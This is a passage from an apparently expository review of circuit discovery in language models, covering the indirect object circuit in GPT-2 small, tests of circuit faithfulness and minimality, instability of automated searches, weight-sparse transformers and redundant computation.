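A backup may also be present without contributing to the result. Mackie considered two criminals whose boss would have sent others if they had failed. He concluded that their act did not cause the result, because the result would have happened anyway. Strevens thinks this is a mistake, and that Mackie's own definition avoids it. A true description of what the two criminals did can entail the result without mentioning the boss's other men, so the two criminals' act is an INUS condition. The other men are not a cause, because a description in which they bring about the result would have to include the false statement that the boss sent them.

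Halpern reaches the same verdict about Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle would have stayed whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw.

This solution requires variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. If the model contains only the two throws and the shattering, Suzy's and Billy's throws are interchangeable, like the lightning and the match. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, compare this problem with a switch that sends current through one of two circuits, either of which turns on the same light. Most people would say the switch does not cause the light to be on. Under Halpern's modified definition it does, because the light depends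 on the switch when the unused circuit is held off.

Lee and Bareinboim offer a definition that accepts Suzy's throw as a cause and rejects the switch, provided that the model includes the intermediate steps, such as whether each rock hits the bottle. They show that in a coarser model, where Billy's rock breaks the bottle whenever Suzy doesn't throw, her throw has the same structure as the switch. Any definition that rejects switches must then reject her throw too. The two throws are enough to predict that the bottle breaks, but an explanation must also include the hits to distinguish the actual cause from a backup.

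### When the argument holds

The argument from irrelevance works for the fire that needed both the lightning and the match. More generally, it works for any set of parts S where the outcome occurs exactly when all of S is present. Every sufficient set then contains S, so S is the only smallest one, and the order of removal does not matter. Each member of S makes a difference whatever else is present, and nothing outside S ever does.

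This condition fails if any member of S has a substitute, and researchers have found spare components in language models. It also fails if a part outside S can interfere with S, as v₂ does with v₁ when v₃ is absent. Showing that S is sufficient by itself rules out neither possibility, so researchers would have to test for both. Even if the condition holds, it determines only which parts to mention, not how abstractly to describe each one.

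The outcome must also be the one the reader wants explained. On an ordinary evening, a hospital's lights run on power from the grid, so an explanation of why they are on can leave out the emergency generator. But an electrician who asks why the lights would stay on in a power cut needs an explanation that includes it.

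## The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John sat down to lunch, John gave the menu to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, because John is giving the menu. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced most of this ability in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. They also proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, which later researchers have used, criticised and tried to replace.

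### The indirect object circuit

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues measured its performance by the logit difference, which is the raw score (logit) the model gives to the correct name as the next token minus the score it gives to the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. At each step they replaced a head's contribution with the one it makes on a sentence with three unrelated names, and kept the heads for which this mattered. The circuit has three main groups of heads. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads pass this on and reduce the later heads' attention to John. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The other heads include some that detect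 the repetition by another route, two that make the correct answer less likely, and eight backups that take over when the name movers are ablated.

The figure of 26 includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running. Ablating any one MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all the later MLPs together destroyed the behaviour.

Their account also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without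 the circuit. The prediction also needed only the three-step algorithm, so it would have been the same if the circuit had contained 15 heads or 40.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the heads in C run normally and all other heads are set to their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. M is the full model, and C∖K is C without the heads in K. The first criterion, faithfulness, requires a small value of

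$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's score.

Faithfulness alone cannot reveal a missing duplicate. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either is enough to produce the answer. C₁ is perfectly faithful, but an account that mentions only C₁ leaves out half of the mechanism. The second criterion, completeness, therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike under further damage. For every set K inside C, the following should be small:

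$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

C₁ fails when K is all of C₁, because removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, while the model still answers correctly using C₂. The 26-head circuit did well when Wang and colleagues chose K at random or removed a whole group of heads. When they searched for the most damaging K, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by their own criterion.

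The third criterion, minimality, is meant to exclude heads that do nothing. For every head v in C there must be some set K of other heads in C for which this is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The choice of K makes this requirement lenient. In the example with two circuits, removing a head from C₁ changes nothing as long as C₂ is running. But if K is all of C₂, the same head becomes indispensable, so C₁ and C₂ together count as minimal. Under the four formal definitions from earlier, the combined set is not even quasi-minimal, because no single removal breaks it. Wang and colleagues' criterion checks whether each head can matter under some circumstances, so it tests relevance more than size. All 26 heads passed, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

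A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the two heads that oppose the answer, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. A researcher who wanted the smallest faithful circuit would have chosen it. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because the smaller one failed even the milder completeness tests, although the two circuits did about equally badly in the search for the most damaging K.

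### Passing all three tests

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván showed that these formulas can give odd results. Their toy model adds the outputs of three nodes. Node A performs the task, and the other two always output −1 and +1. These constants cancel, but if only one of them is present, the model's output is completely wrong.

An incomplete circuit can become complete by losing a part. The circuit {A, −1} is unfaithful, and therefore incomplete, because completeness includes faithfulness as the case where K is empty. Adding +1 would make it complete, but so would removing −1, which leaves {A}.

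The second oddity is that the circuit {A, −1, +1} passes all three tests even though the smaller circuit {A} also passes them. If the constants were slightly noisy, {A} would be the more faithful of the two. Niels and Iván conclude that a minimality test should include removing whole groups of nodes, as subset-minimality does.

The XOR network is a more extreme case. Eight of its sufficient sets leave out the idle node v₆, and all eight, from {v₁} to the set of five, pass all three tests. Removing a node takes the same term out of both the circuit and the network, so their outputs stay equal. The tests therefore don't favour either explanation, that the network copies its answer or that it reconstructs it. The completeness test also never removes a node outside the circuit, so {A} passes even though deleting −1 from the intact model would ruin its output.

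### Comparing circuits with chance

Wang and colleagues had to judge for themselves that an effect of 1% was large enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used statistical tests instead. They examined two circuits that engineers had built into transformers and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones. The discovered circuits were the indirect object circuit and three others, which continue repeated text, complete variable names in Python documentation, and choose a later year in sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19".

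The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. The independence test removes the circuit from the model and checks whether the remainder's scores are still related to the full model's. For minimality, Shi and colleagues estimated the effect of removing a useless connection by adding random paths to the circuit and measuring how much the score changed when they removed a connection from one of them. A circuit fails if removing any one of its own connections has an effect that is not clearly larger than this.

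| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two built-in circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeated text | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The two discovered circuits that passed the minimality test come from very small transformers. In GPT-2 small, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, without making either noticeably less faithful. Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's connections.

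These results are compatible with the finding that all 26 heads are relevant. Shi and colleagues removed one connection at a time and left the rest of the circuit running, so a connection to a backup head could easily look useless. Wang and colleagues had included the backup heads to make the circuit more complete. Whether those heads belong in the circuit depends on whether it is meant to explain the model's behaviour when parts are damaged or during normal operation.

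### Size depends on the threshold

Most circuit searches are now automated. They estimate the importance of every connection, then keep just enough of the highest-ranked ones to reach a chosen level of faithfulness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the usual target as at least 80%.

The faithfulness target can determine which of two models seems to have the simpler mechanism. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same billion tokens, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. Adversarial training adds small disturbances to the encoded input, chosen to cause as much error as possible, so that the model learns to withstand them. Both copies still preferred the correct name in at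 least 99.4% of indirect object sentences. The table gives the number of connections each copy needed to reach a given level of faithfulness.

| Training | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% the ordinary model has the smaller circuit, at the usual 80% the two circuits are the same size, and at 95% the ordinary model needs eight times as many connections. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and its circuit at 95% includes about half of them.

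Elimadi tested only certain sizes, each roughly double the last, so the true numbers lie between one tested size and the next. The sizes that tied at 80% may therefore differ, and the eightfold gap at 95% could be as small as fourfold. Adversarial training's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared with other strengths of disturbance and with a second body of training text. The reversal at 70% is less certain, because one of the other adversarially trained models needed only 512 connections there, and Elimadi does not regard anything below 85% as a circuit.

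The adversarially trained model looked simpler through sparse autoencoders, regardless of the threshold. At the relevant sentence positions, 1,196 latents were active in its dictionary, compared with 1,612 for the ordinary model, and its activations were easier to reconstruct. Inferring a smaller circuit from these results would have been correct at the 95% threshold but not at 80%.

A circuit does not always become more faithful as it grows. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) describe a sentence on which a circuit of 31 connections came within 27% of the full model's behaviour, while some larger circuits were off by about 80 times that behaviour. They attribute such extremes mainly to the faithfulness formula, which divides by the full model's effect, a number close to zero on some sentences. Averaging over many sentences makes the curve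 of faithfulness against size smoother. But Shi and colleagues found ups and downs in the average for the indirect object circuit too, so after one circuit reaches a faithfulness threshold, some larger ones may still fall below it.

### Instability across data and settings

Repeating a search on slightly different data can produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran searches on 100 random resamples of each dataset, for three tasks and three language models. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their connections.

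One cause is that a connection's importance varies from sentence to sentence. When Méloux and colleagues measured it exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With the kind of fast approximation most searches use, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

The choice of settings had an even larger effect. In a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights, changing how the search estimates and combines importance scores produced some circuits whose overlap with the most typical one was less than 0.1. Some of this variation may reflect poor circuits more than different good ones. On the indirect object task, these circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of the sentences.

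Better estimates can reduce the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher developed a scoring method that follows each activation more closely as the input changes from one sentence to another. Across four models and three tasks, the circuits it found from different samples overlapped at least as much as those found by the standard method, and often more.

Differences between circuits caused by wording are harder to remove. Wu, Tonin and Cevher searched for a separate circuit for each sentence and found that sentences built on different templates gave different circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Training a model to have very few connections did not clearly solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues had found a fairly high overlap of 0.80 after rephrasing prompts, but they did not rephrase the agreement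 task, and they averaged over many sentences before choosing each circuit.

Such averaging can merge two mechanisms into one circuit. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger Meta model, by mixing addition with an unrelated task, recalling which object is in which box. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections. They scored the circuits on a scale where 1 means that a circuit matches the full model and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit.

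| Data used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed data is mostly a combination of the other two, although it looks the best of the three. It shares 55% of its connections with only the box circuit, 15% with only the addition circuit and 28% with both. A researcher couldn't tell from its size or faithfulness that it contains two mechanisms.

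The same may happen within what people regard as a single task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect object sentences or changing active sentences to passive ones. They tested whether a circuit found on one variant remained faithful on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. One-way transfer is ambiguous, since one variant may need only part of the mechanism that the other needs. The seven pairs with no transfer are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

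### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Comparing circuits of equal size would avoid some of these problems if faithfulness reliably identified the better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using circuits that four automated methods found for four language-model tasks. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on one set of prompts. On 100 new prompts, they checked how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model (or, on the later-year task, a valid year). In both tests, they replaced activations outside the circuit with those from other prompts.

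Depending on the method, the circuit that scored higher on faithfulness did worse on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Under these conditions the losses from choosing that circuit were usually small, averaging about one to two percentage points. Some of these errors may arise because a circuit can come close to the model's probabilities without giving the same answers. When the faithfulness test used zero ablation, the error rate rose to between 38% and 44%, and the average loss for one method was almost 12 points.

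Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to ablation, which replaces the signals that a circuit's components normally receive. A circuit can score well because it works well with the replacements, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less accurately than another circuit. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored some of the full model's original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, including on new prompts.

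This shows that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit wins. It is weaker evidence of how often they are the main cause, because the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair and needed only one to succeed. Restored signals can also carry information that the circuit would not compute on its own. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their test on new prompts measures behaviour rather than mechanism.

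Their measurements also show that a circuit that passes a minimality test can be less faithful to the model's behaviour than one that fails it. The published circuit for Python documentation, which had passed Shi and colleagues' test of minimality, gave the same answer as the full model on only 34% of new prompts. The indirect object circuit, which had failed the test, gave the same answer on 99%.

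### What researchers check besides size

Researchers still don't have to meet any standard before they publish a circuit. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for shared guidelines, such as testing explanations on held-out and altered inputs, using several kinds of prompt, reporting failures, and running the same method on a random model to see whether it produces an equally convincing result. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report how stable each circuit is under resampling and how much the settings matter.

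In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing connections, then applied it to seven behaviours not used in training. Khadka compared the sizes of circuits only when they were about equally faithful, and made three further checks: removing the circuit from the full model should destroy the behaviour, a random circuit of the same size should not reproduce it, and the circuit should contain the heads earlier researchers had identified.

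The program's circuits did well on all three. Removing them eliminated almost all of the behaviour, random circuits of equal size scored zero, and they contained 42 of the 44 known components for the six behaviours with published circuits. The last figure is less impressive because these circuits had between about 480 and 1,200 connections in a model with only 144 heads, so a large circuit could include many of the right heads by chance. The comparison also assumes that the published circuits are correct, but the indirect object circuit, the most closely studied, contains unnecessary connections and fails its discoverers' own test of completeness.

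## Networks trained to have few connections

Circuits in ordinary language models are hard to check partly because each neuron is connected to thousands of others. Gao and colleagues changed the model rather than the method of searching for circuits. They trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero, hoping these would contain small circuits, and compared them with dense models, whose weights are almost all nonzero.

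Having few connections is different from having few active features. In a sparse dictionary, only a few latents are active on a given token, but each may still affect many others. Leo Gao's post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues that setting weights to zero is the most straightforward way to ensure that features interact sparsely. Gao regards the need to train a new model as a drawback, but one worth accepting because the resulting circuits are so clean. Deleting connections from a trained network may not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation.

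### Training and pruning

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code. After every update, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They kept every weight at first, then reduced the share they kept over about half of the training run, down to one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A weight that had been set to zero could return if a later update made it large enough.

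The parts of their circuits are much smaller than attention heads. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. A connection is one nonzero weight between two nodes. The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. The tasks include closing strings with the right quotation mark and remembering whether a variable holds a set or a string, since `.add` should follow a set and `+=` a string.

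To find a circuit, they gave every node a switch and trained the switches while the weights stayed fixed. With k as the number of nodes switched on and λ as the price of a node, the training minimised

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda k$$

A switched-off node is fixed at its average activation over the training text. An on-off switch has no slope that training can use, so the researchers used the slope of a smooth curve instead. They then looked for the smallest number of nodes that reached a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

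Circuits in a sparse model had, on average over the tasks, about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with equal loss on the training text. Deleting a circuit from the intact sparse model severely damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

With the total number of weights fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but also made the models worse at predicting code, as measured by training loss. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights gave both smaller circuits and a lower loss. Computation is the obstacle, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little work. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. They had not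 solved how to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as an unsolved problem a year later.

### How one model closes a string

The 12-node circuit for closing strings works in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer computes two numbers at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark and so detects quotes. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
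2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first number to decide where to look and the second as the information to copy. At the end of the string it therefore attends to the opening mark and brings back its type, which determines the closing mark.

An attention head normally weights earlier tokens by comparing the current token's query with their keys. In this circuit the query hardly varies, so the keys alone determine the weights. To check this, Gao and colleagues held the query constant across all of the training text. This did less than a fifth as much damage as deleting the query.

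The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. Some of the circuit's nodes respond to the same thing throughout the training text, but others do not. The account therefore covers nearly all of how the sparse model closes strings, but only part of what those components do.

### Predicting a failure from a circuit

The bracket-counting task was a stronger test. The model has to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. Gao and colleagues concluded that one attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, and that a second head detects nesting from a high average.

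Averaging is an unreliable way to count open brackets because the average also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one open bracket averages 0.05 and a nested list with two averages 0.10, so a threshold of 0.07 separates them. If the first row of the nested list extends to 80 tokens, its average falls to 0.025 and it looks flat. Conversely, unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list should make the list look nested.

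Both predictions were correct. Long nested lists caused errors in the full sparse model as well as the pruned circuit, and the errors varied with the strength of the averaged signal. Stray brackets in a comment also caused errors in the full model. Dense models of similar ability made errors on long lists too.

This is better evidence than a low task loss, because the researchers predicted the failures from the mechanism and then found them in the intact network. It is less conclusive for the dense models. They may also average over brackets, but a different counting method could fail on long lists too, and the researchers did not examine the dense models' internals.

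The circuit in this example is also smaller than the part of the network that performs the task. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out 59 other nodes with 1,217 more connections. One omitted head, in the next layer, does essentially the same averaging as the first. Gao and colleagues removed it for simplicity and scaled up the first head's output to compensate. The prediction about long lists still holds because both heads average, but a prediction about what happens when the first head fails would not.

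### Small circuits for tasks the model never learned

Three months after that paper appeared, Drori (2026) repeated the work in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, using two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three language tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then tested whether they accurately described the models they came from.

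One test used a nonsensical version of a pronoun task. The original task is to predict the right pronoun, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he". In the altered version, the correct next word is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A model would not have learned this rule from stories, yet pruning found circuits of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about ten nodes, so circuit size gave some indication of which task was real. But without the real task for comparison, a 30-node circuit would have looked like a genuine finding.

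A search through circuits can overfit. A network with 10,000 nodes has more than 10⁸⁷ subsets of 30 nodes, and some of them will do things that the whole network does not. Drori cites earlier experiments in which masking alone made networks with random weights perform well on images.

Some nodes also changed their function after pruning. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but its activation in the full model did not depend on whether the sentence was a question. In the pronoun task, a head in the full model attended strongly to the name. The circuit had lost the parts that direct this attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes carried a signal only at names. Someone who studied only the circuit would not learn that the full model attends strongly to the name.

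The last test used new prompts. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. On sentences with two people of the same gender, where these rules give different answers, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it was not relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, so they failed to predict the model's behavior there despite being small and accurate on the data used to find them.

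### How a few nodes can stand in for many

Layer normalisation, a step in which a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size, is part of the explanation. Suppose 50 nodes in the full model each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 5. If the stream has size 10, rescaling it to size 1 reduces that total to 0.5. A circuit with only five of those nodes adds 0.5 before rescaling. But if pruning has also shrunk the stream from size 10 to size 1, rescaling leaves the 0.5 unchanged, so the five nodes appear to have as much effect as all 50.

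Drori blocked this effect by recording the scaling factors from the full model and imposing them on the circuit. In the example, the five nodes would then contribute only 0.05. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They also did better on same-gender sentences in one model but worse in a smaller one, so normalisation does not explain the whole problem. Gao and colleagues' method has another source of amplification, because it rescales a circuit's final scores before measuring its loss. They say it is unclear whether this rescaling is justified in general.

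Circuit size also depends on the choice of ablation. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, as in the original paper. With averages, the pronoun circuit grew from about ten nodes to about 100, though Drori now thinks the larger circuits may have been more faithful. A commenter on the post had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, so neither method reliably gives the smaller ones. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, set each deleted component to the constant that harms performance least, which produced smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods.

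The failures of Drori's circuits weaken one argument for trusting the published circuits for Python. They do not show that the published circuits are wrong, since Drori's came from a different ablation. Gao and colleagues argued that unnatural activations should hurt a circuit far more often than help it, so average ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. That is plausible for a circuit picked without regard to its score, but a pruning algorithm searches for the rare combinations that help.

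The original paper also reports that its circuits fail a stricter test, causal scrubbing. Part of this test replaces the values of each supposedly irrelevant node with those it has on other, randomly chosen inputs. In early experiments, even this part was much harder to pass than average ablation.

### Blaming the pruning method

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is at fault and that the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile. The evidence supports this, since all the failures appeared when most of the network was switched off, and the bracket prediction succeeded in a network that was fully switched on. But the claim that sparse models have circuits one sixteenth the size also depends on pruning. Nobody yet knows whether sparse models would keep this advantage under a pruning method that selects for faithfulness, and Drori proposes testing this as a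 next step.

A comment on Drori's post suggests a remedy. Instead of always deleting every node outside the circuit, an adversarial optimisation is used to choose which of them to delete in order to maximise the loss. A milder version chooses them at random. In both versions, a circuit can no longer rely on one particular set of nodes being deleted.

In the XOR network, for example, an adversary can make {v₁} fail by leaving v₂ running without v₃, so the smallest circuit that passes is again the set of five nodes that the intact network needs.

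An adversary with too much freedom can also break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. The commenter's group makes the adversary choose one set of deletions for a whole batch of inputs, so it cannot tailor the deletions to each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also uses adversarial ablation during training to learn components of a model's weights.

### Reading single weights

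Another way to avoid the problem is to delete only one weight and leave the rest of the network intact. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) do this, record where in a text the model's predictions change, and ask a language model to write a short rule for those places. For example, deleting one weight from the Python model changes its predictions at the words "import" and "from".

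They score a rule with two checks. Putting the weight back only where the rule applies should undo most of the damage, and putting it back only where the rule doesn't apply should undo almost none. A weight counts as interpretable if its rule scores at least 0.75 out of 1 on both checks and applies to no more than half of the text. The second check and the limit on coverage exclude vague rules that apply nearly everywhere.

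| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on one new text | Nonzero weights that pass reliably across ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they were trained on the same stories. Repeated testing widened the gap between them from about twofold to about sixfold. The percentages vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same with every rule-writing model tried.

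These rules describe the sparse model itself, and pruning cannot have created them. However, they cover a minority of its nonzero weights, and they specify when a weight matters but not what it computes. They also complicate the idea that a neuron is the natural unit. One neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights have separate rules, including rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

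Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Each layer of their story-writing model has 8,192 MLP neurons, but only the eight strongest can be active on any token. In their main example, 11 neurons are enough to predict "eat" after a sentence about a hungry boy. The model without those 11 still gives "eat" a fifth of its original probability, so other neurons can partly replace them. On 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the next word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

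### Getting from a sparse model to a dense one

All of these results are about models that researchers built to be explained. To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with bridges that translate each layer's activations from one model to the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on colons had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore has some internal direction that controls the choice of mark, but the experiment does not establish that it computes the choice by the same two steps as the sparse model.

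In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) retrains a finished dense model so that one behaviour fits into a smaller circuit. Each round removes the connections that seem least important, then trains a small add-on to the weights until the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's outputs. If accuracy on the task or general language ability falls too far, the method undoes the round and tries removing fewer connections.

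Across four behaviours and eight models, retraining gave smaller circuits than the best search without retraining in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. In 29 of the 32, the same procedure with the weights held fixed gave larger circuits, so the retraining accounts for most of the gain. Of the 19 circuits small enough to test every subset of their connections, 11 were subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller subset worked. The worst of the others kept 12 connections when three would have been enough.

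For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit has 24 attention heads, of which 17 have published roles. It keeps all three main name movers but drops three of the eight backup name movers. A search of the original model finds a circuit with the same accuracy that has 61 heads, including 25 of the 26 published ones. Condensation therefore removes parts of the known mechanism as well as unexplained heads.

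The retrained circuits chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and they lie mostly along connections that already ranked as important before retraining. They are therefore useful for predicting the original, but less reliable as a description of its mechanism. When Senthil Kumar altered the signal that the published account assigns to the S-inhibition heads, the answer flipped as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit but in only 64.5% in the unmodified model, probably because the original has other routes to the answer. Senthil Kumar accepts that the circuit describes the retrained model and only closely tracks the original.

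Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to stay nearer to the original weights. They approximate a weight matrix W by a product of two matrices that consist largely of zeros:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. When one matrix was replaced, the circuits needed fewer connections than circuits from other methods that preserved the model's predictions equally well, under both average and zero ablation. Exact factorisations without zeros needed more connections, so the reduction comes from the sparsity rather than from splitting the matrix in two.

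Small errors add up when all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small are replaced with sparse versions. The loss was 3.90 and fell to 3.44 after Yan and colleagues retrained the nonzero entries. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but needed more than a hundred times as much text. In both models, about 68% of the weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest Python models.

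When only one matrix is replaced, the method explains a close approximation of the original model. The full version explains something closer to a replacement for GPT-2, because the model is retrained to predict the next word correctly, not to agree with GPT-2. Yan and colleagues also score each circuit against the factorised model it came from, so even a perfect score would not measure how well the circuit describes GPT-2 itself.

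## Redundant and distributed computation

Retraining can fit a behaviour into a few connections, but ordinary training does not require a network to do a job in only one place or one way. A job is redundant when several parts can each do all of it, and distributed when many parts each do a little. Multiple realization occurs when different networks do the same job in different ways, just as a pendulum clock and a quartz watch keep time by different mechanisms. Researchers often treat these three as one phenomenon, but the smallest sufficient set leaves out something different in each case.

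### What the smallest set omits

Suppose 100 attention heads each add 0.02 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 2, while the rest of the model favours the wrong answer by 1. The right answer then leads by 1. Ablating any one head reduces the lead to 0.98, so the model still gives the right answer. Any 51 heads are enough to keep the right answer ahead, so there are about 10²⁹ smallest sufficient sets, and each omits 49 heads that contribute as much as the ones it includes. If the circuit has to keep 90% of the lead, the smallest set has 95 heads.

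Now suppose that two heads can each supply the full 2-point lead, and that later layers use whichever signal is larger. One head is then enough, even if the whole lead must survive. A stricter standard would restore the heads omitted in the distributed case, but the second head here would still be left out, however much of the lead must survive.

Comparing single and joint ablations distinguishes distributed from redundant computation. The effects of ablating the 100 weak heads one at a time add up to 2 points, the same as the effect of ablating them all together. Ablating either of the two strong heads alone has no effect, but ablating both lowers the score by 2 points.

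With multiple realization, the smallest set may include everything in its own network. One network could consist of only v₁ from the XOR example, and another of only v₂ and v₄. Both output x₂, but a description of one network is false of the other.

An ablation study that counts only changed answers can make distributed computation look redundant. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines how models answer questions about pictures that conflict with general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed some answers, and in 85.5% of those cases no single-head ablation could have changed the answer. But single-head ablations did reduce the original answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so the heads were making partial contributions and were not simply redundant. In PaliGemma 3B, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

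### Backup heads and self-repair

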